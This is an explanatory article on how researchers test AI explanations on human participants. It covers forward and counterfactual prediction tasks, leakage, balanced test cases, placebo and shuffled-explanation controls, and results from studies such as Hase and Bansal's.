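# Testing AI explanations on people: experiments that measure whether users judge a system more accurately

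## What it means to test an explanation on people

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. It mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that generate text, images, examples or numbers to show why a system behaves as it does. To test a method on people, a researcher shows its output to participants, asks them questions about the system, and checks their answers against what the system does. Usually other participants answer the same questions without the explanation, so the researcher can see what difference it made.

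Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a test of this kind on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decision points in a small war game, an AI agent had to attack one of the objects on a map, and the participants predicted which. After each prediction they learned what the agent had done, and some also saw heat maps, in which the brightest objects are those that most affected the agent's calculations.

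One of these participants had seen heat maps for the agent's first three decisions. For the fourth, the participant predicted that the agent would attack an enemy tank, reasoning that the tank had the least health of any enemy object. The agent attacked something else. Many other participants made the same kind of mistake, and 77% of all predictions for that decision were wrong.

People's sense of how well they understand an explanation is a poor guide to how accurately they judge the system. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people explanations of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. With heat maps, participants picked the right goal 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Participants also rated how well they understood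 the explanations, but these ratings did not correlate with accuracy for any of the four explanation methods.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An explanation can accurately describe the system's computation, appeal to the person who receives it, or help that person judge the system more accurately and with appropriate confidence. An explanation that does one of these may not do the others.

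An explanation has high fidelity if it accurately reflects the system's computation, which researchers can often check without recruiting participants. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that people will understand the system. Anderson and colleagues took their heat maps directly from the agent's own neural networks, without simplifying them, and most participants still mispredicted the fourth move. People can go wrong when they interpret what a heat map shows. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 critique of heat maps for game-playing agents by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, collects interpretations that no observation could refute, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The heat map in that case may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent misunderstood anything.

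An explanation with low fidelity can still leave people well informed. One common technique is to train a small decision tree to copy the choices of a large neural network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the tree only approximates the network. Someone who studies the tree could still predict the network's choices quite well if it copies them well in the situations that come up.

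Questionnaires can measure whether people like an explanation by asking how clear, satisfying or convincing they found it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these ratings measure opinions but don't show whether the explanation helps anyone do anything. The evidence supports their objection. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tend to raise people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on their measured understanding.

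Anyone who has to decide whether to deploy, correct or overrule a system most needs to know whether its explanations help people judge it more accurately. Neither a fidelity score nor a satisfaction rating measures this.

### Beliefs, confidence and reliance

A person's mental model is what that person believes about how a system works and what it will do. Where such a belief matches what the system in fact does, it is a faithful judgement. (A faithful explanation is something else: one that matches the system's internal computation.)

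Experimenters cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to infer it, and their choice of method can change the result. Anderson and colleagues used two methods. They counted participants' correct predictions, and at the end of the session they asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions, then scored the descriptions against a list of concepts. Participants who saw two kinds of explanation, heat maps and reward bars, wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. But at three of the 14 decision points, the group that saw both had the lowest predictive accuracy and the group that saw neither had the highest. Some participants who saw both complained that they could not work out which maps and bars mattered.

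Part of testing an explanation on people is measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a system's output on inputs whose output they have not seen.

Experiments need to measure confidence separately, because a person can hold a wrong belief tentatively or with certainty. Calibration is the agreement between people's stated confidence and the share of their judgements that are correct. Someone who is "80% sure" of each of fifty predictions is well calibrated if about forty of them are correct. Towers and colleagues found that their participants were generally overconfident.

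Beliefs about a system matter in practice when a person has to decide whether to follow it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) measures failures of both kinds as proportions in a diagnosis task with AI advice. Overreliance is the share of cases the AI got wrong that the person also got wrong, and underreliance is the share of cases the AI got right that the person got wrong.

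### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many of the systems in these experiments are agents, programs that act repeatedly in some environment. They learn by reinforcement, or trial and error guided by a score. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position and health of every object on the game map, and picks an action, such as attacking a particular fort. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designer assigns to outcomes. In the war game, the agent's first attack earned 21 points for damaging an object and 100 more for destroying it.

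An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the agent's death. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, so a trained agent will often pass up points now for more later. This is one reason its individual moves can confuse people watching it.

To weigh the future, many agents learn Q-values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which one standard algorithm, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

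Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In the war game γ is 0.9, so 100 points two steps away count as 81. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, though these values are learned estimates and can be wrong.

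### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. LIME (2016) makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP (2017) splits the output among the features with a formula game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff among players. Saliency maps, the heat maps used in the experiments above, show the scores on an image. Anderson and colleagues made theirs by altering one thing at a time in the game state, such as deleting a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the network's output changed.

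Saliency maps sometimes help lay people. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues showed participants two agents playing the game Breakout, one of which depended on hint pixels in the picture. After watching only video, 67.7% thought that this agent mainly used the ball. After seeing the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the maps displayed the answer to the question participants were asked.

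Explanation by example shows a person how the system behaves, perhaps through a clip from the agent's training that resembles the present situation or a summary of the most important moments. One method that Milani and colleagues describe ranks states by the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), on the reasoning that a choice deserves attention when a mistake would have serious consequences.

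A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the system to act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues showed non-experts three images side by side: the original state, an altered state in which the agent takes a different action, and a picture highlighting the changes.

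Reward decomposition applies to agents that learn from rewards. The designer splits the reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. These values add up to the total: Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with one term for each reward type c. The screen shows them as bars, so a person can see, for example, that the agent predicts a large gain from destroying a fort and a small loss from damage to a friendly city. In the war game, the bars revealed that the agent had wrongly learned to predict heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

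Written rationales give reasons in ordinary language. Some systems fill in fixed templates. Others generate free text after training on explanations that people wrote for an agent's actions. Milani and colleagues are wary of this free text because it can be plausible without having any connection to how the agent decides. People may then trust the agent more without good reason.

### With or without people: three levels of testing

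*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluation methods by how close they come to real use. Most of the later literature has adopted this division.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether the explanation improves their work. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much a human-written explanation would have helped. Success is strong evidence because the test is the task the system is meant to support. However, these studies require time from experts, who are few and busy. Johnson also notes that even studies built around high-stakes tasks seldom attach any consequence to participants' errors.

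Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task. Lay participants are cheaper and far more numerous than specialists, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is. The war game and the Ms. Pacman study are both examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants to predict an output, to say what change to the input would alter it, or to pick the better of two explanations. The last task measures which explanation people like, so a study can involve human participants without testing whether they judge the system accurately. A long-standing concern is that success on a simplified task may not predict what happens in a clinic or a control room.

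Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for explanation quality, such as fidelity or the number of features an explanation mentions. This is inexpensive and fast, and it needs no ethics approval. But a stand-in is useful only to the extent that evidence shows it tracks human understanding, so Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve this level mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated, or for methods too immature to test on people. The stand-in can also be hard to compute. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls it very challenging to measure how well feature attributions reflect the model.

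One argument for testing explanations without people comes from *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents. It argues that relying heavily on human evaluation rewards persuasiveness, because people favour simple explanations whether or not these show how the system works. This is a good argument against asking people what they think of an explanation. It is much weaker against asking them to predict what the system will do, because a persuasive but misleading explanation should lead to wrong predictions, which the experimenter would see.

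Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the levels. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to learn which methods suit which tasks and which easier measures predict success. They acknowledged that filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

### How often researchers test people

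The most quoted figure for the share of explainable AI papers that include human evaluation is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user test" or "end-user feedback". Three people read and scored each of these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found some form of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

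The share is unreliable because nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so a paper that reports its experiment only in the body text counts as having none. The search terms also leave out the word "study", so the phrase "a user study" in an abstract would not be enough for a paper to qualify. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. Counts based on reading the papers are higher than 7%. Saulières reviewed 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents and found that 55 of them, or 23%, evaluated their method with a user study. In a 2021 review of 25 papers on the same subject, Wells and Bednarz named the lack of user studies as a particular limitation. Suh and colleagues cite a tally in which 17 of those 25 papers had no user testing, and a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five tested with users.

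Roughly a fifth to a third is therefore a better estimate than 1%, at least for the papers that reviewers select. That is still low for a field whose central claim is about human understanding. Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues scored included no test because the method's inventors considered it explainable by design.

Not every user study tests what people have learned. Among the 128 papers with human evaluations, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the system explainable. The review by Rong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many go further. Of its 97 papers, 25 are listed under objective measures of understanding, such as predicting the model's output. Others measured how well people detected a model's faults or made decisions with its help, which is also relevant to accurate judgement. The rest relied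 on impressions such as trust, satisfaction and ease of use.

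## Asking people to predict the model

Someone who understands how a system behaves should be able to predict what it will do. Two of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested rely on this idea. In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the resulting output, then works out how a change to the input would affect the output.

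### How the two tasks work

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. In a forward test, participants read a review and predict the model's label. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's label, whether or not the model is right. Participants who see that a review is favourable therefore lose the point if the model labelled it negative. Over N reviews, the score is the share of matches:

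accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

Here gᵢ is the participant's prediction for review xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is the model's label, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise.

In a counterfactual test, participants see a review, the model's label and sometimes an explanation of that label. They then see the same review with a few words changed and predict how the model will label it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's harder version, participants make an edit themselves that they think will change the label. The researcher scores each edit by running the edited text through the model and checking whether the label changes.

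People predict some answers correctly without any explanation, so an explanation should be judged by their accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a current version of this test for language models. In the first phase, the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, then predicts the model's answer to the second question. In the next phase, the predictor also sees the model's explanation of its original answer.

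### Explanations that give away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original description of the forward test, participants receive an explanation of the same input whose output they have to predict. This makes the task trivial with many explanation methods.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) includes an example from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input. The example explains the model's label for a film review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". It lists a baseline of 0.54 and weights for five words, such as −0.18 for "cynical" and +0.15 for "look". The weights add up to −0.13, which brings the total to 0.41, LIME's estimate of the probability that the model labels the review positive. Since this is below 0.5, the label is very probably negative, and it was. A participant could get this answer from the last line of the explanation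 without learning anything about how the model treats reviews.

Leakage occurs when an explanation contains the answer to the test question. Hase and Bansal found three studies from 2018 and 2019 that used the same cases for explaining and testing. A written rationale can also leak the answer. For example, one that praises a film's acting reveals a positive label almost as surely as a stated probability would.

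### Four rules for a fair test

Hase and Bansal designed their own experiment around four rules. Each prevents one way an explanation could seem useful while teaching people little about the model.

Participants studied explanations of some inputs and predicted the model's outputs for others. This kept the explanations from leaking the answers, so participants had to generalize from what they had studied. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

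They also compared each participant's predictions with those the same person had made after seeing the same examples without explanations. Without this baseline, researchers would credit the explanation with whatever people had learned from the examples or already knew, which can be a lot. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed and asked, without giving any explanation, which of two new posts the feed's algorithm would rank higher. Participants averaged 85% accuracy when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea that people apply in much the same way, such as popularity or severe toxicity. For the other algorithms they averaged 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

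Balancing the test cases by whether the model is right prevents people from scoring well just because they know the subject. If a model is right on 90 of 100 reviews, a participant who can always tell whether a review is favourable can score 90% by giving the true label every time, without knowing anything about the model. If the researcher instead picks 50 reviews that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong, the same strategy scores 50%.

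Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of four kinds of case, which also defeats anyone who always gives the same answer. With 32 test reviews, it works out like this:

| True label | Model's label | Reviews | Matches from giving the true label | Matches from always answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Negative | Positive | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Negative | Negative | 8 | 8 | 0 |
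| Positive | Negative | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 32 | 16 (50%) | 16 (50%) |

The counterfactual test used edits chosen so that each had an even chance of leaving the model's output unchanged, so someone who always repeated the original output would again score about 50%.

Balancing makes the test unlike ordinary use. The model in the example errs on a tenth of real reviews but on half of the test reviews. A participant who predicts correctly on 80% of the reviews that the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong would score 70% on the balanced test, but 78% on ordinary reviews (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60). Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting participants' accuracy separately for reviews the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

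Finally, participants had to answer every question. Optional answers would inflate scores for explanations that apply to very few cases. If a rule covers 5 reviews in 100 and predicts the model perfectly on those, participants who may skip the rest can score 100%. If they have to guess on the other 95, they average 52.5%, which better reflects how little they learned about the model from the rule.

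### What Hase and Bansal found

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal screened out two and discarded the data of another who had finished suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 students took a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

Some tests used film reviews, and others used tabular data from which a neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, the student worked with LIME or one of four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model's output would very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. The prototype method showed a similar known case on which the network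 had based its output. A composite method combined LIME with these three.

The forward test had four phases:

1. Students studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

The counterfactual test needed only two rounds of prediction, one without explanations and one with them.

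Practice could have improved students' answers between rounds, because by the later round they had spent more time with the material and were answering the same questions again. Hase and Bansal's argument that any improvement must come from the explanations is therefore too strong. A placebo group, which receives material that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case, would separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

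Two of the changes in accuracy that Hase and Bansal report were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 percentage points (p = .014), with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032), with an interval from about 1 to 18. The other changes ranged from −2.64 to +7.36 points.

Neither positive result is strong. Hase and Bansal analysed the same answers twice, once by type of data and once by type of test. Each analysis covered five methods and two categories, giving 20 overlapping comparisons in total. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would still fall below p = .05 on average, and they found two.

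They also claim more than their results show. They conclude that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual prediction on tabular data, but the 11.25-point gain combines the two tests. When they separated the tests and pooled the data types, LIME gained 5.70 points on forward prediction and 5.25 on counterfactual prediction, and neither gain was significant. The tabular result comes from only 179 answers, about as many as three students would produce. The prototype result is harder to interpret because the prototype method is its own neural network, so students who used it were predicting a different model from everyone else.

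The experiment doesn't show that the other explanations are useless, either. For the composite on film reviews, the estimated gain was 3.80 points, plus or minus 11, so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Because students could not look back at the examples while predicting, this kind of forward test also measures memory as well as understanding. Some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

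Individual questions suggest why explanations so often failed to help. The model labelled one review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." In the edited version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", and the label flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after students saw explanations. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once that word was gone. LIME gave tiny weights to all three changed words, which suggested that changing them would make no difference. Both explanations described what supported the original label, but students needed to know what would overturn it.

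Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. The composite was among the best-rated explanations, yet it did not clearly improve students' predictions.

The experiment's lasting contribution is a design that controls for leakage, knowledge of the subject and the examples themselves, any of which could have produced a high score in earlier simulation tests.

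### Reading an explanation and remembering it

Hase and Bansal got their best result with weights on tabular data, where Anchor's rules did less well. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared these two forms directly, with 340 people recruited online. Each participant did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, for a total of 27,200 (the paper reports over 27,600). The researchers collected the data mainly to check CoXAM, their computer model of how people reason with explanations, but the human results are informative by themselves.

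An AI system classified either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes of each. One group of participants saw rules in the form of a small decision tree. A second group saw weights, and had to multiply each attribute by its weight and add the results. A third group saw a random mixture of the two. The explanations described the system's general behaviour rather than individual cases. Each participant had the explanation on screen for some trials but not for others.

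Participants in the rules group correctly predicted the AI's output on 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials when they could see the tree. Their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both when they couldn't. Participants in the weights group did about equally well with and without the weights on screen. The rules group was more accurate than the weights group on mushrooms with explanations visible (78.7% to 65.6%), but less accurate on wine with explanations hidden (63.9% to 72.3%).

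Interviews with 24 students in an earlier stage of the project help explain the drop. Students followed the branches from the top when they could see the tree, but when working from memory they mixed up thresholds or forgot which attribute came next. Students given weights could ignore the exact numbers and remember only that a wide mushroom, for example, pointed towards one class.

The trials with a visible explanation have another form of the leakage problem. The researchers hid the tree's final prediction, but anyone who traced the branches correctly could recover it. They had also chosen cases on which the tree agreed with the AI 90% of the time, so a participant could score about 90% just by reading the tree carefully. These trials test whether people can use an explanation while they have it, which is useful to know if real users will have it too. The trials without a visible explanation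 come closer to testing what people have learned.

Even those trials lack a proper baseline, because every participant saw explanations on other trials and learned the AI's answer after each forward prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take the weights group's steady scores as a sign that people absorb weights more easily than rules. That may be right for wine, but on mushrooms the weights group scored only 65.6% with the explanation visible, so participants may have made little use of the weights in either condition. A comparison group that never saw an explanation would settle the question.

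The researchers also balanced the cases by the AI's output rather than by whether the AI was right. This probably did little harm, since they labelled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about mushrooms would hardly help. A bigger limitation is that the results only describe people who could already read the explanations, because another 300 people failed the comprehension check and never took part.

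In the counterfactual trials, participants changed one attribute to try to flip the AI's output. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, but on mushrooms the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones, but the percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing is right 50% of the time on a forward trial with two possible answers, while the success rate of a random edit depends on the case. Some cases may be impossible to flip by changing one attribute.

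Participants with rules also made smaller changes, perhaps because they moved a value just past the threshold in the tree. The tree only approximates the AI, so crossing its threshold may not change the AI's output, and some participants could have failed because they followed the explanation exactly.

### Predicting a language model

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the counterfactual test to a language model's explanations of its own answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the altered version. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

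The explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers in 700. They raised people's confidence in those predictions much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The type of edit affected volunteers' accuracy more than the explanation did. When Hong and Roth replaced a word such as "all" with "some", volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time before they saw any explanation. When the edit overturned an assumption in the question, they were right only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. Many had assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, but that is right only when the edit doesn't change the answer. That assumption would have given them no advantage if GPT-4's answer had changed for half of the edits, as in Hase and Bansal's design.

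The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations helped and misled them. Volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led them to predict wrongly. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, but that detail did not determine GPT-4's answer.

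### Right predictions from a wrong account

A person can also predict a system well while being mistaken about how it works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, could check for this because they had written the system's rule. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether it had a peak or a valley at a particular place. The place varied from curve to curve, and random bumps elsewhere made it hard to find.

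A heat map marked the important stretch of each curve. It also appeared on the test cases, but it did not reveal the answer because it showed where to look without showing whether to expect a peak or a valley. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it.

The researchers varied how much the highlighted stretch overlapped with the part that mattered. Participants averaged 69% correct with full overlap and 62.5% with 85% overlap. With 70% and 55% overlap, they were close to guessing, at 54.4% and 52.5%. Even accurate heat maps helped only some people. In the group with full overlap, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many others stayed near chance.

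Baer and colleagues then asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of those 23 successful predictors, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the curve's general trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate certain highlighted shapes with a class without correctly understanding the rule.

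The feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues had a similar result with more familiar material. About 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly while giving an account of the algorithm that matched it weakly or not at all. Those whose account matched completely averaged 97.5%, so a correct account helps but isn't necessary for a good score.

People can be wrong about how a model works and still predict it well if the rule they have in mind picks out mostly the same cases as the real one. Someone might believe that a feed promotes angry posts when it promotes toxic ones. Most toxic posts are angry, so this person will predict most rankings correctly, but will be wrong about angry posts that are civil and cruel posts that are calm. If the test contains few such posts, the mistake will hardly affect the score. To find out which rule a participant has in mind,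 an experimenter has to include cases where the possible rules lead to different predictions, and score those cases separately.

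## Comparison conditions and what each one rules out

The measured effect of an explanation depends on what the researcher compares it with. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 people guess the ages of faces in photographs. People guessing alone were off by 10.0 years on average. Those who also saw a neural network's guess were off by 8.4 years, and those who saw that guess with a heat map of the pixels that influenced it were off by 8.0 years. Most of the two-year improvement came from seeing the network's guess, and the remaining 0.4 years was not statistically significant. Without the group that saw only the guess, the whole improvement could have been attributed to the explanation.

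### The answer without the explanation

Some studies leave out this third group. In one experiment, five anaesthesiologists tried to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with a system's predictions and SHAP explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that the doctors never worked with the predictions alone, so their improvement is not evidence that the explanations helped. An experimenter can also separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation within a single case, by recording one decision after the prediction appears and another after the explanation does.

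When participants have to predict the system's output, the experimenter can't show them that output. The comparison group instead sees the same examples without explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's baseline. This rules out the possibility that any improvement came from the examples alone.

### Placebos

Even with a suitable answer-only group, people who get an explanation have something extra to look at. Whatever it contains, it might make them concentrate or make the system seem competent. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared ratings from 128 people with and without explanations written by a language model. With explanations, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.26, but any fluent paragraph might have had the same effect.

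To test whether the mere presence of an explanation affects users' judgments, researchers can use a placebo explanation, which carries no information about the case at hand. The idea goes back to a 1978 psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would often accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. If users judge a system more accurately with a real explanation than with a placebo, the presence of an explanation alone cannot account for the difference.

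Suppose three groups of 100 people judge whether a system's answers are right. People who see only the answers judge correctly 60% of the time. Those who also see a placebo explanation score 67%, and those who also see the real explanation score 68%. The real explanation improves accuracy by 8 points over no explanation but by only 1 point over the placebo, so 7 of the 8 points came from having something to read.

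If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin on each difference is about 2.8 points. The 8-point gain is therefore clearly real, but the 1-point gain is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4.

In a condition much like a placebo, Chu and colleagues gave the network a name, Pat, and a picture, and showed its guesses without a heat map. People in this group were off by 8.0 years, the same as the group with real heat maps.

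### Two studies of empty and useful explanations

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics through practice puzzles. When someone made a wrong move, the program recommended the best one. One group got only the recommendation. A placebo group also read remarks such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have inferred from the recommendation. A third group read what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help.

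The same researchers repeated the comparison with a different task in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). The 189 participants, 63 per group, chose the ages at which people should start claiming US Social Security benefits to get the largest lifetime payout. After each of ten practice scenarios, all participants saw the best answer. The placebo explanation restated that this answer paid the most. The actionable explanation gave a reason they could reuse, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test scenarios, again without help.

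| Test result | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The chess score is 1/√(moves × seconds). Each puzzle takes two correct moves, so a score of 0.129 corresponds to a perfect solution in about 30 seconds, and 0.102 to one in about 48 seconds.

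On both measures, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group (p = .024 for chess and p = .0025 for Social Security), but not significantly better than the group without explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups in either study. In the Social Security study, satisfaction ratings for the program that gave placebos and the one that gave useful reasons were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, so a researcher who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the difference between the two programs.

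The Social Security result is more reliable than the chess result. In the chess study, 97 people attempted test puzzles, but the researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 attempts and 70 people. Explanations could affect whether people finish, how long they take and how many mistakes they make, so the filter may have changed the result. It removed 12 of the 37 people in the actionable group and only 6 of the 31 in the placebo group.

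Comparing with a placebo made the benefit look larger here, although people usually expect a placebo to shrink it, as in the example with 300 people. The actionable explanations reduced the Social Security error by 0.53 years compared with the placebo, but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. If an empty explanation distracts people, a real one looks more helpful beside it because it distracts them less, so a study needs both comparisons.

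Between the practice and test scenarios, error fell by 0.43 years in the actionable group and by 0.36 years in the group without explanations. A before-and-after comparison of the actionable group alone would have credited the explanations with an improvement that came mostly from practice.

The researchers wrote the actionable explanations themselves. Their results show that good content can help people learn a task, but not that any automatic explanation method produces such content.

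### Explanations taken from another case

An empty remark carries less information than a real explanation, but it is also often shorter and vaguer, and it may sound less expert. A shuffled placebo avoids these other differences by attaching real explanations to the wrong cases. The vocabulary, format and average length stay the same, so a difference in results has to come from whether the explanation matches the case.

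A researcher can build a placebo condition by shuffling the explanations among the cases so that no case keeps its own, an arrangement called a derangement. With more than a handful of cases, a random shuffle produces one about 37% of the time, so the researcher can reshuffle until it does. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo of this kind with language models in place of human readers.

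Shuffling explanations across decisions without restriction will often produce nonsense. If the system refused a loan and the explanation gives reasons for approving it, readers will notice and may conclude that the system is broken. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) has a control explanation with the same problem: "Alice should attend the first meeting because it is spring". A real explanation might do better than this one only because it is less absurd.

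The remedy is to shuffle explanations among cases with the same output. If loans A, B and C were all approved, A can take B's explanation, B can take C's and C can take A's. Refused loans can be shuffled the same way. The researcher should also remove or standardize names and figures that would reveal the swap. A separate group of readers can then try to identify which explanations belong to their cases. If they spot the swaps easily, the shuffled explanations are unsuitable as a placebo.

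Borrowing an explanation from a similar case can understate the value of the real one. If two similar loan applications were refused for the same reason, the borrowed explanation is largely true and the real one will seem to add little. Shuffled explanations also reveal general facts about the system, such as that it often weighs income heavily. The comparison therefore measures the value of having the right explanation for each case, and it can miss what people learn from the whole set.

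Shymanski and colleagues separate random or misleading explanations from placebos and consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline. They are right if the question is whether an explanation beats empty text, but wrong explanations can test whether people notice a bad explanation. The results so far are discouraging. Chu and colleagues showed one group random heat maps that highlighted the background instead of the face. Participants rated these maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for genuine maps, and their guesses were not significantly worse than with genuine maps.

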